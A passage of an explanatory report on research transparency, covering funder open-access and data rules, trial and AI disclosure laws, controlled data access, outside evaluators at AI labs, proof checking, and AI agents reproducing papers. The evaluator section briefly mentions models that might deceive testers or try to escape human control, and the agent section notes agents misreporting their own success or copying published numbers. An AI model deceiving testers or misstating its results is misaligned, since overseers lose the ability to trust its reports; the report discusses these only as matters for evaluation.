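Most agencies have done what the memo asked. *Federal Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that seven of the nine agencies reviewed had issued new plans or policies. SPARC, a non-profit that promotes open access, found in May 2026 that most agencies' policies were in effect. But the White House now seems to be repealing the memo. *Scholarly Publishing Costs Under Scrutiny by Trump Administration* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that a House committee has asked the National Science Foundation (NSF)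 to pause its new access policies until the repeal is complete. Repeal wouldn't automatically cancel the agencies' own rules. Since 2008, Congress has also required NIH-funded papers to be free within 12 months of publication, so the worst likely outcome for those papers is a return to a delay of up to 12 months.

The administration still wants the public to read the papers for free, but it doesn't want to pay publishers for this. A rule proposed on 29 May 2026 would generally stop researchers from using grants for publication costs, unless a statute requires the spending or the agency approves it. PLOS (2026), a non-profit open-access publisher that depends partly on publication fees, objected that the rule would make research harder to access and reuse. An official estimate from 2022 put taxpayers' spending on open-access fees at $390 million to $789 million a year. Authors can usually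 meet the NIH rule without a fee by depositing their manuscript, so the change would hurt fully open journals more than readers. van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, reports that in November the NSF dropped a plan to bring its grantmaking into line with the proposal.

President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 on "gold standard science" directs agencies to publish the data and models, including source code, behind influential science that they produce or use. The duty covers only material an agency already has, so academics with a grant don't have to hand over anything new. There are exceptions for personal and confidential business information, and each agency handles violations itself.

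The guidance for carrying out the order is even less strict about code. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that agencies should require data-sharing plans in grant applications but only encourage researchers to deposit their raw data and code. The guidance, from the White House science office (OSTP, 2025), defines reproducibility as independent researchers testing a hypothesis by several methods and consistently getting the same answer. This definition is closer to replicability, and a study can meet it with no code released. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the agencies' own plans mostly continue or expand their existing practices.

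Goldman and Barbati-Dajches, writing in *The BMJ*, argue that the order undermines the transparency and integrity it claims to protect. They have some reason to be suspicious, because in January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not public. A court threw it out within weeks. The rule would have made the agency discount some of the best studies of air pollution and death rates, which rely on health records that researchers had promised patients to keep confidential. Rules that limit which studies a government may use can therefore do damage that rules about what researchers must release do not.

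The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes that federally funded researchers disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" that AI models use in their research, as quoted in Insights Association's *Vermont Restricts Collection and Use of Minors Data*. Most hospital images are sensitive, proprietary or both, so the clause would have little effect on medical AI. It also doesn't cover code, and as a recommendation it binds nobody until an agency writes it into its grants and enforces it. AIP reports that the plan also proposes that agencies consider the impact of an applicant's earlier datasets when they award grants. This might achieve more, because it would give researchers some of the credit they now miss out on when they share data.

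### Funders in Europe and private foundations

Wellcome, a British charity, has one of the clearest rules on code. Since 2017 its grantees have had to share the data behind a paper when the paper is published, along with any original software that others need to view the data or replicate the analysis. The Gates Foundation requires immediate access to the underlying data, and its definition of data is broad but doesn't mention code. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, requires authors to tell readers which software and other tools are needed to check a paper's conclusions, but doesn't normally require authors to supply them.

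| | Paper | Data | Code | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Free at publication | As much as is appropriate | Encouraged | Legal, ethical and technical limits |
| Wellcome | Free at publication | Data behind the paper | Required if needed to repeat the analysis | Patients' privacy, intellectual property |
| Gates Foundation | Free as a preprint | Data behind the paper | Not named | Legal and ethical limits |
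| Horizon Europe | Free at publication | "As open as possible, as closed as necessary" | Authors describe it | Privacy, security, commercial use |

Each funder enforces its own terms, mainly through progress reports and the threat of withholding money. Horizon Europe's exception for commercial use is broad because companies often take part in its projects. A company that plans to sell a mammography model can cite that plan as a reason to keep the data closed, even though the public paid for part of the work.

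### Trial laws

Companies face the strongest sharing requirements in medicine. A 2007 US law requires whoever runs a drug or device trial beyond the earliest stages to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Summary results are due within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though a company can delay them while its product awaits approval. The sponsor also has to post the protocol and statistical analysis plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine violators more than $10,000 a day, and NIH can withhold grants. Sponsors don't have to release patients' data or the analysis code.

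In the European Union, the medicines regulator publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. It began in 2016, suspended most of this work in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in September 2023. A clinical report can run to thousands of pages and has far more detail than a journal article. In 2014, independent reviewers who had obtained the full reports on the flu drug Tamiflu found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, contrary to earlier claims. So a detailed report can expose a weak result even when patients' data stay private. But companies can black out confidential business information, and the regulator never carried out its plan to release data on individual patients.

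Neither law would have helped readers of Google's breast-screening paper. The American law covers device trials that follow patients forward in time and compare groups, whereas Google ran its model on stored images. The European reports cover only medicines. When the FDA clears a device for sale, it publishes a summary of how the company tested it, but the summary contains no code and far too little detail to rebuild a model.

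### AI laws

The EU's AI Act requires companies to summarize the data used to train general-purpose models. The official template for the summary, issued in July 2025, asks them to name the largest public datasets and list the 10% of internet domains from which they scraped the most content, though small companies can list fewer domains. Companies with models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

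Companies also have to document their design choices and training methods, and give this documentation to the Commission if it asks. The Commission can therefore get much closer than the public to the detail needed to reproduce a model. Developers of freely licensed models are mostly exempt from this documentation, but they still have to publish the public summary. The Act doesn't apply to models that researchers build and use purely for science.

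California has two AI transparency laws, both in force since January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources, approximate amount and dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets, but in March 2026 a judge declined to suspend it while the case continues. The other law covers frontier models, which take more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They may remove trade secrets from both documents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for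 each violation.

These laws address copyright and safety, and a company can comply with all of them without publishing a learning rate, a line of training code or the exact data. A disclosure such as "We used licensed news archives from 2015 to 2024" may help a newspaper decide whether to take legal action, but it doesn't contain enough detail for anyone to train a model. A mammography model falls outside all these provisions because it is neither general-purpose nor generative and is far too small to be a frontier model. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will cover many medical devices, but they had not taken effect by the end of 2026, and most of the detail they require goes to regulators.

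### One mammography model, three sources of money

Suppose three teams build the same mammography model, test it on stored images and submit their papers to *Nature* in 2026. A university team has an NIH grant. A company uses its own money. Another university team has money from a company and a licence to use a hospital's images. Before the journal applies its own rules, they have to release the following:

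| | University with NIH grant | Company with own money | University with company money and licensed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Free at publication | No duty | No duty, and the sponsor may review it first |
| Images | Share, probably with controlled access, or justify not sharing | No duty | No duty, and the licence probably forbids it |
| Labels and predictions | Probably count as data, so share or justify | No duty | Depends on the contracts |
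| Training code | Encouraged | No duty | No duty, and the sponsor may own it |
| Weights | Not named in the policy | No duty | No duty, and the contracts may forbid it |

The journal's rules, which its editors can waive, apply to all three teams. So public funding gives readers access to the paper and perhaps the images, but no funder requires any of the three teams to release its training code. If Wellcome had funded the university team, the team would have had to share the software needed to repeat the analysis. If the three teams had submitted their papers to *The BMJ*, all of them would have had to include their analysis code. For code, the choice of journal can matter more than whether the funding is public or private.

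Mixed funding makes little difference to whether the images are shared. If an NIH grant paid for one student on the third team, NIH's policies would apply to the research, because they cover work that NIH supports even in part. The paper would become free to read, but the team could cite the hospital's licence as a legal reason to withhold the images, and NIH would probably accept that reason.

The NIH team would also have to register a prospective trial and report its results, because NIH requires this for every trial it funds. The other teams would have to do so only if their trial met the legal definition, although most leading medical journals would still require registration.

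Google paid for the study by McKinney and colleagues, and the seven Google employees who signed the reply to the study's critics owned stock in the company. Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who wrote the critique, had support from a National Cancer Institute grant. The grant put little pressure on them to share, because the critique produced no data and appeared before NIH's current policy. Several of them also had ties to companies, including shares in medical AI firms and a gift of hardware from the chipmaker Nvidia. None of this affects their main point, because any reader of the study could see that two of the three learning rates were missing.

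### Do researchers follow the rules?

NIH's rule on papers shows how much enforcement matters. In 2005 NIH began asking researchers to deposit their manuscripts, and at first fewer than one in twenty did. Deposit became compulsory in 2008, and by 2012 about three-quarters complied. NIH then announced that it would hold up grant renewals for those who didn't, and in May 2013 authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, about twice the earlier monthly average. Some of those manuscripts must have been old papers, but the timing leaves little doubt that the announcement caused the increase.

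In a 2018 *Nature* article, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders. About 90% of papers funded by NIH or Wellcome were free to read, but only 23% of those funded by Canada's social science council were. Medical researchers had a well-known archive, which explains some of the gap, but NIH and Wellcome were also the funders that withheld money from researchers who ignored their open-access rules.

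Funders have had less success with data. A group of ecologists tried to obtain data from 315 projects financed by the trustees of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill settlement. All the projects were supposed to share their data, but the ecologists got data from 26% of them. Preparing data for others to use can take weeks, whereas depositing a finished manuscript takes minutes, and a funder can't easily tell whether a dataset is complete.

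It is too early to judge NIH's data policy. The 1,100 plans NIH evaluated only describe what researchers promised to share. The first grants under the policy started in 2023 and often run for four or five years, so much of the data isn't due yet. There is even less to measure for code, because few funders require researchers to share it.

Companies comply with laws on reporting trial results more often than universities do. In 2018 Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 7,274 trials in the European register whose results were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11%. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high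 for companies as for universities. Some publicly funded trials also missed the deadline. The US health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020 and found that 37 had reported late or not at all.

Fear of fines can't be the main reason companies do better. At $10,000 a day, a trial that is a year late could cost

$$365 \times \$10{,}000 = \$3.65 \text{ million}$$

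but by 2024 the FDA had sent only a handful of formal notices and fined nobody. Drug companies have staff whose job is to file such reports, and they need the regulator's goodwill for their next product. At a university, the task often falls to a doctor who has moved on to another study. This is a reason to expect that AI companies would also comply with a clear legal duty to publish their test methods, if a government created one.

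### What public money can buy

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a large language model and release everything needed to repeat the work. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, intermediate versions, the training code and the programs that rebuild the dataset. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners opted out. This weakens the claim that copyright prevents developers from being open about training data, at least for a team willing to do without some of the text.

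The main training run took about six million hours of processor time. Renting that time at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. A government can easily afford this, but an ordinary research grant can't cover it.

OLMo, a family of fully open models, began mostly with private charity at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. In August 2025 the NSF promised Ai2 $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million for open models that scientists can use. Since 2024 Ai2 has released the training data, code, logs and many intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Outsiders can therefore search the training text for the source of a sentence the model has written, or check whether a test question was in it, which no commercial model allows.

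Both projects are well behind the best commercial models. They show that full openness is practical at a scale most academics could never pay for themselves, but not that a laboratory could be equally open while competing with the best models and still recover its costs. Public budgets may be too small to fund work at that level. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2021 Google spent more on DeepMind alone than the US government spent on all non-military AI research.

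### When companies pay academics

Public and private research have become hard to separate. OLMo, for example, received money from Nvidia. Companies also fund doctoral students, give professors free computing time and employ some of them while they keep their university posts, as Facebook did with Joelle Pineau of McGill University.

What sponsored academics can share depends on their contract. Universities usually insist on the right to publish, and the sponsor usually gets a month or more to check the paper for confidential material and patentable ideas. The contract may not cover code, or may give the sponsor ownership of it. A gift of money or computing time often has no such conditions, so two professors with the same sponsor can differ considerably in what they are free to share.

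Aitken and colleagues cite research in which academics with industry funding published more and could study newer and more interesting topics. They also cite critics who compare technology companies' funding of AI research to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They treat heavy reliance on industry as a risk but stress that they have not proved that companies control the field's direction. A company can influence research without suppressing results, by funding work on its own models and leaving other questions unfunded.

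Company funding also makes it harder to compare universities with companies. Aitken and colleagues classified papers by the authors' stated employers and did not check the acknowledgements, so they counted company-funded university papers as academic. If sponsors discourage the release of code, some academic papers lack code because of company policy, and the effect of company money is larger than the measured gap between academic and company papers.

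Funders and universities could fix part of this in the contract. A university could accept a company's money on the condition that the university can release the training code and hyperparameters after a short delay, and a hospital could license its images on the same condition. Some sponsors would refuse, but the university could then decide whether the project was worth doing on their terms before anyone had trained a model, while it could still turn the money down.

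## How can a result be checked when code or data stay private?

Outsiders who can't download the code or data can still check parts of a result. Approved researchers can rerun a study on the original hospital records, a reviewer can recompute a score from a file of predictions, and anyone can verify some mathematical proofs with free software. With each method, readers still have to trust something they can't check, such as where the predictions came from or what a company cut from an evaluator's report.

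### Opening patient records to approved researchers

Under controlled access, whoever holds a dataset decides who may use it and on what terms. Machine learning researchers know this arrangement mainly from MIMIC, a collection of records on more than 300,000 patients of a Boston hospital. To download it from PhysioNet, a website that MIT runs, applicants must open an account, name a supervisor or colleague who can vouch for them, pass an online course on research with human data, sign a data use agreement, and get approval. The agreement forbids them to identify patients or pass the records on, and requires them to release their code if they publish results.

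A second team can therefore rerun a MIMIC study without asking its authors for the data, but it may still end up studying different patients. In 2017 Alistair Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild the patient groups behind 28 studies that had used MIMIC to predict deaths. In half of the 38 experiments, their group had at least 25% more or fewer patients than the paper reported. The papers had not described precisely enough which patients they included, and a few lines of code would have made this clear.

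OpenSAFELY, the British platform whose users publish their code, is stricter about the records. Researchers never receive them, and instead send their code to where the records are:

1. The researcher writes the analysis on their own computer, using made-up records with the same columns as the real ones.
2. They upload the code to GitHub.
3. The platform runs that exact version inside the secure systems that already hold the records of English general practices.
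4. Trained staff check the resulting tables and graphs, and remove anything that might identify a patient, such as a count of seven or fewer.
5. The researcher gets the checked results, and a public log shows which version of the code ran and when.

The log helps expose selective reporting. If a team ran 20 versions of an analysis and published only the most striking one, a reader could find the other 19 in the log, but not in a script uploaded at the end. However, an outsider needs an approved project to rerun the code, and the numbers may differ slightly because doctors keep adding to the records. The system also suits tables better than neural networks, because staff can see that a table cell contains three patients but can't inspect millions of weights to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's data.

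### Made-up records that make the code run

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A team can publish them with its code so that readers can run the whole program while the patients' records stay private. The simplest generator fills each column separately, for example by drawing ages from the real distribution of ages. A more elaborate one fits a statistical model to the whole table and draws new records from it.

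Readers can then check that the code runs and does what the paper describes. They can also test the code on made-up data with a known answer. If the treatment halves the risk of death in a made-up trial but the script reports that it doubles the risk, the script must have swapped the two groups, as one did in the trial report that *JAMA* retracted and replaced.

Synthetic data can't confirm the published number. If the generator draws age and cancer separately, then in the artificial table

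$$p(\text{age}, \text{cancer}) = p(\text{age}) \times p(\text{cancer})$$

so age has no connection with cancer and a model that predicts cancer from age will do no better than chance, however good it is on real women. A generator that preserves such connections gives more realistic scores, but the closer it gets to the real table, the more likely it is to reproduce a patient with a rare combination of traits. Synthetic data also tend to be cleaner than the originals. If the hospital recorded missing blood tests as 999 and the authors' code treated that as a measurement, readers won't discover it unless the generator copied the 999s too.

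Releasing a small artificial dataset may still be the easiest improvement for software that companies build. Google's critics asked for one with the mammography model. It would not have raised any of Google's concerns about patients, although readers would also have needed the code.

### Checking logs and recomputing scores

Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that many authors won't release their code, whatever conferences do, so they propose that reviewers check two kinds of evidence that are easier for authors to share.

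The first check uses experiment logs, which are files that training software writes as it runs, recording measurements such as how the error fell over time. Authors would submit the logs for their main experiments with their paper. Reviewers would compare them with the text and could notice, for example, that the paper claims 90% accuracy when the log ends at 86%.

In the other check, a reviewer recomputes the score. The authors supply the model's output for every test case, the correct answers if these aren't already public, and the short program that calculates the score from them. The reviewer reads the program, runs it and compares the result with the paper. The conference then publishes a rating of how well the evidence matches, so that later authors can give more weight to comparisons with papers that passed.

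Five experienced reviewers tried this on two example programs. The short one took about five minutes on average, and the longer one, which computed the score in its own way, took 45 minutes to an hour. That seems a manageable amount of time, but the team had prepared these examples, and real authors' files will probably be messier.

The checks should catch many honest mistakes, such as a mistyped number or a bug in the scoring program. They can also reveal that authors left out difficult cases, because the file will have fewer rows than the test set. But they can't stop someone who is determined to cheat. If a test set has 1,000 images and an author wants to claim 90% accuracy, the author can copy the 1,000 correct answers into the results file and change 100 of them. The reviewer's program will compute exactly 90%, because it calculates the score from the predictions without checking that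 the model produced them. Logs are just as easy to forge, since a few lines of code can generate a plausible curve.

Genuine logs and predictions can also mislead. They may come from a model that was trained on the test images, or from the luckiest of 20 training runs. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that their rating certifies neither the training nor the authenticity of the outputs. They still expect it to make cheating harder to excuse. An author could pass off one misreported number as a mistake, but not 1,000 false predictions.

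Results are much harder to forge when someone else holds the correct answers, as in contests where the organisers keep the answers secret and score each entry themselves. Hicsonmez and colleagues also consider a secure outside server to which authors would upload their code, model and data. The server would run the code and produce the predictions, and a language model would search the code for tricks such as stored answers. They think this would cost too much for now. OpenSAFELY does something similar, but only for one kind of data.

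Authors with private data could skip both checks if they gave a reason, which seems too broad an exemption. For a mammography model, the results file needs only a case number, the model's score and whether the woman had cancer, and a reviewer would see it in confidence. Google's critics asked for much the same file in 2020. Health research is also the field where readers are least likely to get the data any other way.

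### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

A company can also let a few outsiders see material it keeps from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such case. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the confidential parts, and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation when METR asked for it. Since autumn 2026, some companies have given outsiders more access by taking in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months.

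The dispute is over what outside evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Stan, who summarises the same story, the companies sought this control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

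The companies' main worry is that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help people with bad intentions, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it already knew chose what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

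One objection is that the secret details are often the evidence an evaluator needs. A person who knew about past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. For instance, how a company trained a model is a trade secret, but it can also help show whether the model learned to deceive its testers.

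A month later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence could be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have weighed it differently, but readers can't judge that without seeing the evidence.

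METR learned something from the private version of Anthropic's report that it could not have got from the company's public documents. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but more likely that it was lower. METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private figures. The public wording was accurate but would have misled most readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

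Evaluators can also publish unfavourable verdicts. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much.

OpenAI's terms differ somewhat. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that would work with the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explain what those two groups agreed to, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

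| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The private risk report and other internal data | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
| What the company may cut | Any non-public information | It may request cuts of non-public information | It may request cuts of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
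| What else it can't publish | – | Results on models used only inside OpenAI | What employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What it may tell readers about the limits | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how cuts affected the conclusions | How cuts or refusals to confirm something affected the conclusions |

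The last row matters a lot because, when a report looks complete, readers won't know to discount its conclusion unless they're told that the company removed the main evidence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

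These checks all depend on the company's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A company can also choose its evaluators, unlike a scientist who publishes in a journal and has no say in who tries to prove them wrong.

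Full access would not solve everything either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's books because they agree on the rules, but an evaluator who certifies that a model is safe is giving an opinion, and other experts need the evidence to argue with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators publicly report whether each one holds. Ordinary test scores are much easier to check, because an evaluator can rerun a fixed test on a private model and publish the score without describing how the company trained the model.

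### Proofs that anyone can check

Some results need no trust in the people who announce them. During the World Cup final in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point $(x, y, z)$ to another point by means of polynomials. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture said that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different points can never land in the same place. With $u = 1 + xy$, the counterexample is

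$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} u^3 z + y^2 u\,(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x u^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere. Yet it maps both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, which anyone can check by hand. Hammersley (2026) notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that other mathematicians had validated the result and were writing about it within a day. They didn't need the model, the prompt or knowledge of how Anthropic had trained the model.

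A human expert may need months to read a long proof. Proof checkers such as Lean speed this up. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or a private model wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the other roughly 400 by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker catches this kind of error when the whole argument is written in its language.

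A reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one. In Lean, for example, $2 - 3$ equals 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless translation could turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the checker would still accept the proof. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it takes a specialist much less time than checking both.

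Readers can verify that the theorems are true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model found the proofs. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If so, it made progress on about 9% of them. Outsiders can't verify that rate, how much computing power each attempt took, or whether anyone helped. The papers are therefore excellent evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about the model. Checking proofs also doesn't work for medical results, because no proof can establish that a program finds 90% of cancers.

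### AI agents that rebuild the code

When a paper comes without code, an outsider can try to write the code themselves, as Raff did for 255 papers and several teams did for AlphaFold 3. AI agents could make this much less work. An agent reads the paper, writes the program, runs the experiment and compares its result with the published one.

Agents have improved at this, though the figures measure different things. *PaperBench*, a test from 2025, awards points for each part of a paper that an agent rebuilds. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports early PaperBench scores of 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Paper2Code, a system that divides the work among several AI agents, later scored about 45%. That score came from an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running it, so it doesn't show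 that Paper2Code outperformed the human experts.

*RECLAIM* has a stricter standard. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the agent has to reproduce one published number, such as 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images, within a set tolerance. A second AI model traces the agent's number to the run that produced it, and an agent that copies the number from the paper scores zero. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the 33 papers without code, reproducing five (15%). With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 31%.

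Current agents can probably do better, because the study didn't test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The four it tested also stopped early, with failed attempts using on average only 29% of the available computing time. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Neither problem was related to what the authors withheld.

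Agents can also learn to deal with gaps in a paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) blanked out figures in 100 papers and trained a small model, Faraday, to recreate them by running the experiments within an hour, on a reduced scale if necessary. Faraday directs a larger model that writes the code. On tasks from fields it had not trained on, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time, according to an AI judge whose preferences human experts broadly shared. The average gain was only 6 to 8%, and the scores give credit for a sensible experiment as well as a matching figure, so they don't show how many results Faraday confirmed.

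An agent might also reproduce a famous paper's code from memory instead of rebuilding it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested for this by giving agents anonymized code and data and asking which study they came from. The agents could rarely identify it. An agent may also be wrong about whether it succeeded. For this reason, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), which covers twelve attempts at four papers, requires recorded evidence for each result and doesn't accept an agent's final message as proof.

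A failed attempt means little while agents fail so often. Suppose nine in ten published results are correct, and an agent reproduces 15% of the correct ones and none of the others. If it fails on a paper, the chance that the paper is correct is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.85}{0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1} \approx 0.88$$

which is hardly lower than the 0.90 before anyone tried. With an agent that reproduces 90% of the correct results, a failure would reduce the chance to 0.47, and the authors would have some explaining to do. They could answer most easily by releasing their code.

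### Does cheap rebuilding make secrecy pointless?

Coding agents make it less useful for a company to withhold code when its paper describes the method completely. If an agent can write the program from the paper in an afternoon, keeping the original code private delays others only by that afternoon.

An AI agent has to guess any settings that a paper leaves out. Google's mammography paper omitted four settings for one network, and even with only four options for each, there would be 256 combinations. An agent could try them all on a small model, but this would be too expensive on a model that takes thousands of chips to train. The search can also produce a false confirmation. If 2% of the wrong combinations give the published score, about five of the 256 will match it, and an agent that stops at the first match will report success even if its settings are wrong. Agents therefore make a list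 of the missing settings more valuable, because it may soon be the only thing they need, beyond the paper itself, to build a working copy.

Agents that make published research easier to check would also make it easier for rivals to copy. In the earlier example of a lab with a 12-month lead, publishing at once cost $90 million because rivals needed three months to copy the method. If agents cut that time to two weeks, the cost would rise to about $115 million. A company may respond by leaving more out of its papers or by not writing them.
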